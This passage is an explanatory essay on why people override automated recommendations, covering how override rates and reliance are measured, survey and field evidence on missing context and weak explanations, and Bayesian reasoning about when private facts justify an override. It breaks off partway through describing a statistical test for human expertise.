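# Why people override automated recommendations: missing context, weak explanation and the design of human oversight

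## What overriding a recommendation means and how it is measured

Hospitals, courts, shops and many other organisations use software that recommends a decision but let a person make the final one. The *recommendation* can be an action, a score, a forecast or an alert. A decision that departs from it, wholly or in part, is an *override*, and the share of recommendations that users override is the *override rate*. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) mention rates of up to 96% for hospital alerts. *Human oversight* is an arrangement in which people can notice a system's errors and correct, reverse or stop its output, which in practice they do by overriding it. Oversight adds nothing to accuracy if people never override the system, and it reduces accuracy if they override correct recommendations.

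Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) describes how Adam Hart, a nurse, refused an order based on an AI alert. He was helping in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that so much fluid might flood her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the order, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. In an earlier account, Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing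 back*, the patient instead received a slow infusion of fluids.

Hart's reason was *missing context*, meaning facts relevant to the case that the person has and the system did not use. The dialysis fits this definition even though it may well have been in the hospital's records. Other nurses in the same article had different complaints. Melissa Beebe of UC Davis Health used a chest-worn sensor whose alerts flagged changes in a patient's vital signs without giving specifics. She lacked an *explanation*, that is, information about how or why the system reached its recommendation, such as the inputs that counted most or a written reason. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, thinks many alerts are wrong. He estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, though Kaiser says it tests its systems rigorously.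 Some people may also dislike taking instructions from a machine. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well. Beebe felt that she and her colleagues got a similar reputation, for resisting technology, because she asked questions.

These reasons can easily overlap, and they do not always lead to an override. Beebe often followed the alarms, but they led to nothing useful. The distinction still matters, because a hospital could have addressed Hart's concern by giving the system more data, but that would not have helped Beebe.

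It is also not entirely clear whether Hart overrode the alert or the standing order attached to it. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was right but the order was wrong for her, and someone scoring the alert would classify the event differently from someone scoring the order.

### The four outcomes

Once it is clear what the recommendation was, there are four possible outcomes, because the recommendation can be right or wrong and the user can follow or override it. Following wrong recommendations is *over-reliance*, and overriding right ones is *under-reliance*. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right, and a user overrides 200 of the 1,000.

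| | User follows | User overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right (900) | 760, right decision | 140, under-reliance |
| Recommendation wrong (100) | 40, over-reliance | 60, error corrected |

The system alone is right 90% of the time. The user's final decisions are right in 760 + 60 = 820 cases, or 82%, so the overrides lower accuracy by eight percentage points.

The user could still tell right recommendations from wrong ones fairly well, overriding 60% of the wrong ones and only about 16% of the right ones. But there were nine times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so most of the overrides were of right recommendations.

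In general, suppose the user overrides *k* recommendations, of which *w* were wrong. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, so the user gains *w* correct decisions and loses *k* − *w*. The net gain is 2*w* − *k*, which is positive only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Here 60 of the 200 were wrong, or 30%, so the net gain was 120 − 200 = −80. No user could have improved on this system's decisions with 200 overrides, because it made only 100 errors. Even if the overrides had included all 100, the net gain would have been zero.

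The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If following a wrong recommendation does harm *a* and rejecting a right one does harm *b*, overriding reduces total harm when *w*/*k* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). If the first mistake is four times as harmful as the second, the threshold drops from a half to a fifth, and the user with 30% is now above it. Having more than two options raises the threshold, since an override can replace one wrong answer with another. If both mistakes are equally harmful and the user finds the right answer only half the time when the recommendation was wrong, more than two thirds of the overridden recommendations must have been wrong for overriding to reduce harm.

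A *justified override* is one that was the better choice given what the person could know at the time. A good outcome doesn't prove that an override was justified, because a person can reject sound advice on a hunch and get lucky. Judging whether it was justified requires reviewing the case. Park and colleagues did this for 382 drug alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A panel of a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and found only 28 of the alerts clinically relevant. Physicians had overridden 355 of the alerts, and the panel judged 340 of those overrides (about 96%) justified.

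The physicians also overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered, so their record was weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues suspect *alert fatigue*, a habit of responding less to alerts after repeated exposure to irrelevant ones. The figures have two limitations. The researchers drew their sample from 20 drug alerts that physicians often overrode, so irrelevant alerts were likely to be common in it. The reviewers' agreement about the physicians' responses was also only fair, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

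### Counting overrides

Even the simple override rate depends on how overrides are measured. The hospital's log listed 182 of Park and colleagues' 382 alerts as not overridden, but when the team read the records, they found that at least 155 of those were overrides. Typically the physician had dropped the order when the alert appeared, then issued the same prescription again within 48 hours. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* counts a clinician as having responded to an alert if it triggered some action beyond acknowledging, deferring or dismissing it, such as opening an order set. By that definition, a clinician can respond to an alert and still not do what it recommended. Rates from different hospitals are therefore hard to compare unless the definitions match.

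A low override rate has an ambiguity of its own, because the user may have been going to make the same decision anyway. Experimenters get round this by asking for an answer first, then showing the advice, then asking again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, and 20 of them used a procedure of this sort. It allows finer measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas:

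- The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer.
- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the user was at first wrong and the system right. It is the share in which the user switched.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the user was at first right and the system wrong. It is the share in which the user stood firm.

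When the answer is a number, a person can go part of the way. *Weight on advice* measures how far:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats, the system forecasts 140, and the manager settles on 110. The weight given to the forecast is the 10 coats the manager moved divided by the 40-coat gap, or 0.25. A weight of zero means the manager ignored the forecast, and a weight of one means they adopted it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) describes the same quantity as a weighted average, in which three quarters of 100 plus one quarter of 140 is 110. Across many people, a mean weight of 0.5 can come from everyone splitting the difference or from half ignoring the advice and half copying it. The weight also doesn't show whether moving was wise. If the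 shop sells 105 coats, the manager moved too far, but the weight is still 0.25.

There is no agreed figure for how much following is too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests that researchers use. Under one test, reliance is excessive if people accept advice more often than the system is right. The user in the invented example passes, accepting 80% of recommendations from a system that is right 90% of the time. Under another, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The user passes again, accepting 40% of the wrong recommendations and 84% of the right ones. Yet they followed 40 wrong recommendations, every one of which counts as over-reliance in the table.

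Combining responses to right and wrong advice in one measure can also mislead, because a higher score need not mean that people spot more errors. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

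Other studies measure the joint result instead of these counts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes work that tests whether a person and system together do better than the person alone. This is a low standard. If the invented user would have scored 75% unaided, a score of 82% with the system easily meets it, even though the organisation would have done better to follow every recommendation.

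In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show that a team that does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone can be classified in contradictory ways. The team seems to be under-relying on the AI. Yet when researchers go through the cases, they often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance by the usual definition. Guo and colleagues argue that the contradiction can be resolved by separating how often a person sides with the system when the two disagree from how well the person chooses when to do so. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly, and they divide the shortfall between these two factors.

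The invented user offers a rough illustration, if we pretend that an ideal decision-maker could spot every error. That decision-maker would override 100 recommendations and score 100%. The user overrode 200, and the best possible score with that many overrides is 90%, so ten points of the shortfall come from overriding too often. The other eight points, from 90% down to the user's 82%, come from overriding the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the system is might fix the first problem, but it wouldn't help them find the errors.

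### Where the distinctions come from

Psychologists were comparing people's predictions with those of formulas long before computers were used at the bedside. In 1954 Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota gathered studies that compared clinical prediction, made by a trained professional, with statistical prediction, made by a simple formula. The studies covered outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professional. Meehl allowed for exceptions, most famously the broken-leg case, in which a person knows a rare and decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

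The vocabulary of reliance comes from engineering psychology. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse* of automation, which is relying on it too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting it, and *abuse*, which is when managers and designers automate without regard to the effect on operators. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

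Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, and that designers often caused them by overlooking how rare the danger was. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients have a condition, and an alarm catches 9 of them but also goes off for 5% of the patients without it. It will produce about 50 false alarms, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. A nurse who dismisses them all will be right most of the time but will miss nine sick patients. If missing a sick patient is twenty times as bad as a wasted check, the nurse should dismiss an alarm only when the chance that it is false exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. Dismissing these alarms is therefore a mistake, though an understandable one, because only 85% of them are false.

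### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys and interviews record stated reasons. They are often the only way to learn about facts that never reached a computer, and only Hart could report why Hart refused. But people may not know why they acted as they did, and what they say about a system only loosely matches what they do with it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with factors such as time pressure and effort affecting whether trust leads to reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Stated reliance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variance in how often they followed the advice.

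Researchers need experiments to find out what causes people to override recommendations. They can give an explanation to one group and not to another, and they know which advice was wrong because they chose the cases. But experiments are less realistic. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and 7 of the papers used a simulated AI. Someone paid by the task has less to lose than a nurse, and usually has less relevant knowledge that the system lacks.

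Logs and case records document professionals at work with something at stake, but they mostly lack the reasons for overrides. The alert system in Seoul did not prompt physicians to explain their overrides, and in six cases the panel could not decide whether the response had been appropriate.

Outcomes matter most, but they are the hardest measure to interpret. In a yes-or-no task with a known answer, researchers can work out what would have happened if the person had followed the recommendation. At work, they usually see only the result of the decision the person made. Hart believed that the fluids could have led to a life-threatening complication, and he may well have been right, but his patient never got the full dose, so the outcome can't show whether he was. To show that overrides improve results, researchers have to find comparable cases in which people followed the recommendation.

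## The reasons people give in surveys and interviews

In April 2026 the research firm IDC surveyed 2,699 decision-makers in 28 countries about AI on behalf of the software company SAS. The most common reason they gave for overriding AI was that it had not explained its decision. Gibson (2026) reports in *For insurers, AI value depends on trust, transparency* that 34.5% cited this reason. According to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026), respondents cited it more than twice as often as incorrect output. If these findings are right, organisations could prevent more overrides by having their systems explain their decisions than by improving their accuracy.

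In a survey of US workers the same year, however, the most common complaint was that AI left out details or context. Researchers who have watched people use these systems at work have also recorded reasons for overriding them that have little to do with context or explanation.

### The SAS survey

Whether more respondents objected to unexplained output or to wrong output depends on how the answers are grouped. Gibson reports that 40% cited bias or unfairness, factual errors, or decisions they felt were unsafe. These are all faults in the output itself, and together they outnumber the complaints about explanation. Factual errors alone look rare partly because bias and safety are counted separately. If "wrong" in Semafor's comparison means factually wrong, fewer than 17.25% of respondents can have cited it. Another 8% cited unsafe decisions, so at least 14.75% must have cited bias.

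If each respondent gave only one reason, weak explanation and faulty output would account for 74.5% of the answers. Missing context and all other reasons together would make up the remaining 25.5%.

In South Africa, by contrast, the leading reason was inadequate context, at 35.1%, and another 21.1% cited unsafe or inappropriate output (Gibson, 2026, *Trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI*). South African organisations also scored above the global benchmark for explainability, so perhaps people start to complain about context once their systems' explanations are reasonably good. But the same organisations scored above the benchmark for data quality too, which ought to have reduced complaints about context. The difference may also be partly noise. If IDC had spread its respondents evenly, it would have had about 96 in each country, giving a margin of error on the 35.1% of nine or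 ten percentage points either way.

It is unclear what respondents meant when they chose the top reason, lack of explanation. The English announcement describes it as the main reason for overriding AI "regardless of whether its output was considered correct", which includes people who thought the output was both wrong and unexplained. In its German announcement, SAS (2026) describes it as the main reason for ignoring results even when people judge them to be correct. That description covers only people who rejected an answer they believed, which sounds unreasonable.

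People may want an explanation so that they can justify a decision to someone else. Technical Review Middle East's *Trustworthy AI practices drive high ROI and business success* notes that the survey focused on banking, insurance, life sciences and the public sector, which are all highly regulated. Suppose an insurer's system recommends refusing a claim, and the claims handler agrees but has to give the customer a reason. Without a reason to give, the handler may be unable to use even a correct recommendation. A record of the grounds for the decision would solve that problem, whether or not it helped the handler spot errors.

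According to Gibson, 97.2% of users in the survey override AI recommendations in at least some cases. This figure doesn't measure how often they do so, and it is compatible with people accepting almost every recommendation. If each person in a large group overrode recommendations at random 1% of the time, about 97.2% of them would have overridden at least one after 356 recommendations, because 1 − 0.99³⁵⁶ ≈ 0.972. Some of the publicity overstated the finding. Technical Review Middle East wrote that 97.2% of users "routinely" override recommendations, and a headline in the German announcement from SAS said that nearly 100% of employees distrust results they cannot follow.

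In a more useful result that got less attention, nearly 80% of respondents told IDC that their organisations override more than 10% of the decisions made by AI agents, and nearly a third put the figure above 30%. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence.) If those answers are right, the organisations' average override rate is at least about 14%, well above the rate required in the 1% example but far below the rates for hospital alerts.

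The answers may not be right, because IDC's respondents were decision-makers involved in their organisations' data and AI projects, while the announcements refer to "users" and "employees". A head of data may have a good idea why the data team stopped using a tool, but can only guess why someone in the claims department rejected a particular recommendation. Estimating how often people override recommendations is harder still. In the Seoul hospital that Park and colleagues studied, even the alert log missed many overrides, and the managers in IDC's survey may have had no log.

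In comments on Australia and New Zealand published in Geekzone's *AI market continues to mature in APAC, SAS report shows* (2026), SAS calls overriding a hurdle that can take up time and reduce productivity and profitability, and says organisations should try to reduce it. Yet Bryan Harris, the company's chief technology officer, says in the same announcement that the best agents can have error rates above 25% on complex tasks. If an agent is wrong 25% of the time and an organisation overrides 30% of its decisions, as many as 25 of every 30 overrides could be of wrong decisions. If the agent is wrong only 5% of the time, at most 5 of every 30 could be. If overriding a correct decision is as harmful as following a wrong one, the second organisation would do better to follow every decision. Fewer overrides would therefore help the second organisation but might harm the first, and the survey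 can't distinguish between them.

The figures on trust also don't fit neatly with the idea that people distrust systems they can't understand. Respondents were less likely to trust agents (66%) than generative AI (76%), which produces text, images and other content on request. This might be because agents are harder to follow, but an agent can also act on its mistakes before anyone sees them, so people have reason to be warier of it even if they understand both systems equally well. In the previous edition of the survey, SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025), respondents' trust in generative AI was 200% higher than their trust in traditional machine learning, although SAS considers the latter far more transparent. SAS interprets this to mean that people trust AI more when it feels human. If so, trust doesn't depend mainly on explainability, though trusting a type of technology in general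 is different from accepting a particular recommendation.

### Workers who say that AI leaves things out

In January 2026, Connext Global (2026) used the online platform Pollfish to survey 1,000 US adults who use AI in their day-to-day work. Asked where AI breaks down, 42% said it left out important details or context, 32% said it caused extra work to fix or redo, and 31% said it sounded confident but was wrong. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, since these shares add up to 105%.

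This is better evidence about ordinary users than the SAS survey, but Connext asked what goes wrong with AI output, not why people override it. Someone who notices an omission may just add the missing sentence without overriding anything. Editing counts as a partial override under the definition used here, and 42% of respondents named editing or fixing as their main follow-up work. But a worker who tidies up the tone of an email and one who reverses the advice in it would both give that answer.

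"Left out details or context" also covers at least two failures. A chatbot may write a poor reply to a customer because it has no record of last week's phone call. Or it may have notes from the call but fail to mention the refund the company promised. Access to more records would fix only the first failure.

Some evidence suggests that the first failure is common. In December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 517 employed US adults, and 76% said their preferred AI tools lacked access to company data or work context, according to Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*. Among workers who used both AI built into their work systems and separate AI tools, 60% thought secure access to company data would improve the quality of their work. This makes sense because many employees use free public tools, and a free public chatbot normally has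 no information about a company's customers unless someone types it in. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 70% of employees who used AI at work said they used free public tools, and only 42% used tools their employer provided.

A person using such a chatbot often knows what information it lacks, because they wrote the prompt. Hart, the nurse in Nevada, was using a system that drew on hospital data, and may not have known whether those data included the dialysis. Missing context is easier to identify when the user controls the inputs, and easier to fix, since the user can add the fact and ask again. The Connext survey doesn't show how many people did that before they complained.

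Fixing the output takes a lot of time, which gives workers a reason to care about omissions whatever their cause. Only 37% of Connext's respondents said that AI was right without fixes most of the time. When it did need fixing, 46% said the fixes took about as long as doing the work manually, and 11% said they took longer. A worker in either group may reasonably discard a flawed draft instead of repairing it, even if most of it is right.

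### Using AI without checking it, and not using it at all

Academic researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, found that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*). The SAS and Connext surveys alone might suggest that scrutiny of AI output is widespread in offices.

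The survey was much larger than the commercial ones, covering more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) recruited people from representative research panels and collected the answers online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The university team led the design and analysis. The share who had relied on unchecked output varied widely between countries. KPMG (2025) gives 78% for China, where 73% also said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 51% and 46% for New Zealand. HR Dive reports that 58% of US workers relied on AI output without thoroughly assessing it.

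Like the 97.2%, the 66% doesn't show how often people did this. Someone who has relied on unchecked output might have done it once or every day. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the same person can reject one recommendation and accept the next without checking it. Relying on unchecked output isn't necessarily over-reliance, since the output may have been right. Checking also takes time, and it isn't worth verifying every suggested slide title.

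Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) describes a survey by Resume Now, a company that offers an AI tool for writing résumés. Of more than 1,000 employed US adults, 35% said that they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. In the Connext survey a few months earlier, only 4% of US workers who use AI said they rarely do follow-up work on its output. The surveys probably differ because they measured different things, not because habits changed that fast. Follow-up work includes editing, and people can edit a document without checking whether anything in it is true.

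In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, a company whose software helps employees use other software, 54% of workers said they had bypassed their employer's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work manually. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) groups them with the 33% who had not used AI at all and describes both groups as avoiding or rejecting the technology. But people who never ask for a recommendation have nothing to override, and nobody can find out whether the advice would have been good.

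Bypassing can also distort override rates. In a hypothetical office, 100 workers each get ten recommendations a week. Twenty sceptics override half of theirs, and the other eighty workers override one in ten. That makes 100 + 80 = 180 overrides out of 1,000 recommendations, or 18%. If the sceptics stop opening the tool, the remaining workers override 80 out of 800, and the rate falls to 10%. A manager might conclude that staff had come to trust the system, even though nobody has changed their mind and the sceptics no longer appear in the data.

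The reasons people give for not using AI are fairly mundane. In the Melbourne survey, 27% of employees never intentionally used AI at work, and 58% of those said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their jobs. A further 19% preferred to work without AI. Only 12% said they did not trust it, though the figure was between 15% and 20% in several rich countries, including the United States and Australia. The preference for working without AI is the closest result in these surveys to algorithm aversion, but it doesn't quite qualify because the survey did not test how well AI would have done these people's jobs.

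Each company behind the commercial surveys found a problem that its own products address. SAS sells data and AI software, and its respondents wanted explainable systems. Connext sells remote staffing, and its respondents wanted human review. Salesforce sells software that connects AI to company records, and its respondents said that AI lacked access to those records. WalkMe sells software that helps workers use other software, and it found workers giving up on AI tools. The respondents probably answered honestly, but a sponsor chooses the questions, the possible answers and the headline finding, which can make one cause look dominant when there are several. KPMG also advises companies on AI, although a university team led the research in that case.

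### What people mean by context and explanation

To learn the reasoning behind a ticked box, researchers have to talk to people about actual cases. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) did this at a child welfare agency through interviews and *contextual inquiry*, in which researchers watch people do their normal work and ask them about it as they go. Unlike in a survey, the worker is looking at the case while explaining the decision, and the researcher can ask what a vague answer means.

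The agency's workers used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, call screeners help decide whether the agency should investigate or dismiss the report. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool uses administrative data to estimate how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. Workers see its output alongside the other information about the report.

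Kawakami and colleagues found that four things guided how far workers relied on the tool:

- what they knew about the family's situation beyond the data in the model
- what they believed about the tool's abilities and limits compared with their own
- pressure and incentives from the organisation
- differences between what the tool predicted and what they were trying to decide

The first reason is missing context. Suppose a caller accuses a father of neglect, and the screener learns during the call that the caller is fighting him for custody. The screener might take the accusation less seriously as a result, or might still decide that it is serious. Either way, a model that works from administrative records has no information about the tone or motive of the call.

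Sometimes the system has the fact and the worker disputes its relevance. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), which describes a companion study by the same researchers, quotes a worker who thought that somebody's time in prison ten years ago was irrelevant to the present. More data about the prison sentence wouldn't settle this, because the worker wanted the tool to give old information less weight. The worker was quite possibly wrong, since events from ten years ago may still help to predict what happens to a family. When workers say that the system lacked context, they may therefore be making a factual claim that they are well placed to make, or a prediction that they may be worse at making than the model.

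The mismatch between prediction and decision is harder to fit into the usual categories. A child may be in immediate danger but unlikely to be taken into care within two years, perhaps because a relative is about to move in. If a screener sends this family for investigation despite a low score, the score is not necessarily wrong. It may be a good estimate of the chance of removal, while the screener is deciding whether somebody should visit now. Explaining the score would at best help the screener see this difference. To make the override unnecessary, the county would have to predict something closer to what screeners decide.

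Organisational pressure is even harder to capture in surveys. A worker may follow a score to avoid an argument with a supervisor, without being persuaded by it. Few people are likely to admit this on their employer's questionnaire, and a list of faults in the AI gives them nowhere to say so. If overrides increase once the pressure goes away, that is little evidence that the tool got worse.

Poor explanation is just as varied. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital. One department looked for breast cancer, another looked for lung cancer, and the third estimated bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured. All three used AI tools that gave results without explaining them. The results often differed from the radiologists' first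 conclusions, which left them more uncertain.

The radiologists wanted to know why the tool disagreed with them in a particular case. If it marks a spot on a scan that the radiologist had considered harmless, it matters whether it responded to the spot's shape, its density or a flaw in the image. The radiologist could accept a mark based on shape and dismiss one caused by a flaw. If the tool shows only the mark, they have to choose between their own judgement and the tool's without knowing the reason for the mark.

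Only the lung specialists consistently took the AI's results into account in their final decisions. They worked to relate each result to their own knowledge, which Lebovitz and colleagues call *AI interrogation*. The other two departments did not do this and left the results out of their decisions. Since all three groups had opaque tools, opacity can't be the whole reason two of them set the results aside. Time, the difficulty of the task and the quality of each tool could all have mattered, and three departments are too few to separate these factors.

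The tools in that study predate today's AI. Many current systems can write out a reason on request, but people still complain about unexplained alerts. Beebe, the nurse with the chest-worn sensor, needed to know what her alerts were about, which is simpler than what the radiologists needed. The child welfare workers' beliefs about what their tool could and couldn't do concern how it behaves in general. A training session might address those beliefs, but it wouldn't tell a radiologist why the AI had marked a particular spot on a scan. All of these people might choose "lack of explanation" on a form like the one SAS used, but each would need a different remedy.

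These studies can identify and describe a reason, but they can't show how common it is. Kawakami and colleagues studied one agency, and Lebovitz and colleagues one hospital. People may also work more carefully when a researcher is sitting next to them. A detailed, sensible explanation of an override is poor evidence that the override was correct. The worker who dismissed the old prison sentence gave a clear reason, but we would need to know what happened to many similar families to tell whether such reasoning leads to better decisions than following the score. Analysts have tried to answer that question with the county's records.

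### Whether people know their own reasons

Even honest people can be mistaken about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible reason, much as an observer might.

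A nurse with a patient's chart is in a better position to explain a choice than a shopper choosing between identical stockings, because the nurse has real differences to notice. But some influences on overrides are just as hard for people to notice in themselves. Someone who has dismissed forty irrelevant alerts in a morning may dismiss the next one out of habit, then look at the chart and find an acceptable reason. Even if the reason is a good one, it didn't cause the override, and giving the system more data might not change what the person does next time.

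More recent research on child welfare suggests that something like this happens with missing context. Researchers analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which have the advantage that nobody was answering an interviewer's questions. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low risk scores. When a score differed from their own view, they said that the algorithm overemphasised past events and certain risk factors and lacked context. They were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score.

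The researchers describe these comments as rationalisations. Caseworkers do seem to have used them that way, because their decisions generally stayed the same whatever the score. But the comments weren't necessarily false. An algorithm that uses historical records does put a lot of weight on the past and does lack some context, but this is true in every case, including those where the score is right. A caseworker who accepts these limits as a sufficient reason to override could override every score they disagree with. "The model lacks context about this family" is a much weaker reason than "the model has no record that the grandmother moved in on Tuesday", although a survey would probably count both as inadequate context.

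A specific claim can be checked. A colleague can find out whether the grandmother moved in, and with enough cases an analyst can test whether children in that situation are safer than their scores suggest. The claim that someone overrode a system because it didn't explain itself is much harder to check. It amounts to a prediction that they would have accepted the recommendation with an explanation, which only an experiment can test. In a survey for the financial technology company Plaid, which Lichtenberg cites, 60% of consumers made a similar prediction, saying they would trust AI more if they understood the "why" behind its logic. They may be right, but an explanation can also reveal that the system's reasons were bad, and some people might have rejected the recommendation regardless of the explanation.

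## Theory: when missing context justifies an override

Meehl's broken-leg case is the standard example of a justified override. A formula with a good record predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the prediction because the injury is certain, the formula does not include it, and its effect on whether he will go is obvious.

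Meehl thought this gave people little licence to override, and he warned that they see such exceptions too often. Most private facts are weaker than a broken leg. Perhaps the man looked tired at lunch, or had read a bad review. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, reported that when researchers showed people a formula's output and let them try to improve on it, the results were worse than the formula's own, though this had been tried in only a few settings. Whether a private fact justifies an override depends on how far it should change the prediction.

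### How strong a fact has to be

Bayes' rule answers this, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common a piece of news is when the predicted outcome happens, divided by how common it is when it doesn't. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 4 to 1 odds of repaying a loan, which is an 80% chance, and recommends lending. A loan officer then learns something about the applicant that is ten times as common among defaulters as among repayers. The likelihood ratio is 1/10, so the odds of repayment fall to 0.4 to 1, which is a chance of 0.4/1.4, or 29%. If the news is only twice as common among defaulters, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance. A bank that lends whenever repayment is more likely than not should refuse the loan in the first case and still make it in the second.

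Of 1,000 applicants with this score, 800 will repay and 200 will default. If the stronger news is true of 10% of defaulters and 1% of repayers, it applies to 20 defaulters and 8 repayers, and the officer should refuse all 28. If the weaker news is true of 10% of defaulters and 5% of repayers, it applies to 20 defaulters and 40 repayers. An officer who treats the weaker news like the stronger makes the mistake Meehl warned about and turns away 40 good customers to avoid 20 bad ones.

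The threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If a default costs the bank three times what a repaid loan earns, the bank should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 75%, and then even the weaker news justifies an override. To change the decision, news has to be more than four times as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay when the threshold is 50%, but only a third more common when it is 75%.

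### Facts the model has already used

This reasoning assumes that the model did not already have the officer's new information. Suppose the officer learns that the applicant has lost their job, but the model had already included that fact, which lowered the odds from 40:1 to 4:1. An officer who divides by ten again double counts the job loss and gets 29%, when the right answer is still 80%.

Partial overlap is harder to spot. The model may have no employment record but may have bank statements showing that the applicant's salary payments stopped in March. The relevant ratio is then the one among applicants with the same model inputs. Among people whose salary has stopped, job loss is probably almost as common in those who repay as in those who default, so learning about it should barely change the odds of default.

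The officer therefore needs to know which facts were among the model's inputs. If there is an even chance that the job loss was one of them, the chance of repayment is halfway between 80% and 29%, or about 54%, and the officer should lend. Overriding makes sense only if the chance that the model had the fact is below about 42%. Surveys count missing context and weak explanation as separate complaints, but here they are the same problem, because without some explanation the officer can't tell whether the context is missing. A full list of inputs would show whether the model had the job loss. A list of the inputs that counted most might not, since it could leave out the job loss if the model had given it little weight. Very strong facts are less of a problem, because the recommendation itself shows that the model lacked them, just as no sensible formula that included the broken leg would have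 predicted a trip to the cinema.

Dawes and colleagues point out that in most studies comparing people with formulas, the person had either the same information as the formula or all of it plus something more. When the information is the same, there is no missing context, and any adjustment is a disagreement about weights. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a decision-maker in this position with a formula that looks much like Bayes' rule:

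final odds = *δ* × (recommended odds)^*γ*

Here *δ* depends on features of the case that the person notices, and *γ*, which lies between 0 and 1, represents a tendency to pull strong probabilities towards the middle. If *γ* is 1, *δ* acts as a likelihood ratio. But the algorithm has already used every feature that goes into *δ*, so the person counts those features twice. In one example *δ* is 1 and *γ* is 0.5, and a loan manager treats an 80% chance of repayment as 67%, because the odds fall from 4 to their square root, 2. The officer with the weaker news also arrived at 67%, but for a good reason, and their estimates alone would not show which of them had learnt something. Xu and Dean's model fails whenever the person has private information, and they accept that some readers will find it hard to believe that the person has none.

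### Testing for information the model lacks

Researchers can check whether experts have information of this kind without asking them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that needs only the model's inputs, the experts' decisions and the outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Pair up cases that have the same inputs, or nearly the same.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the experts' two decisions.
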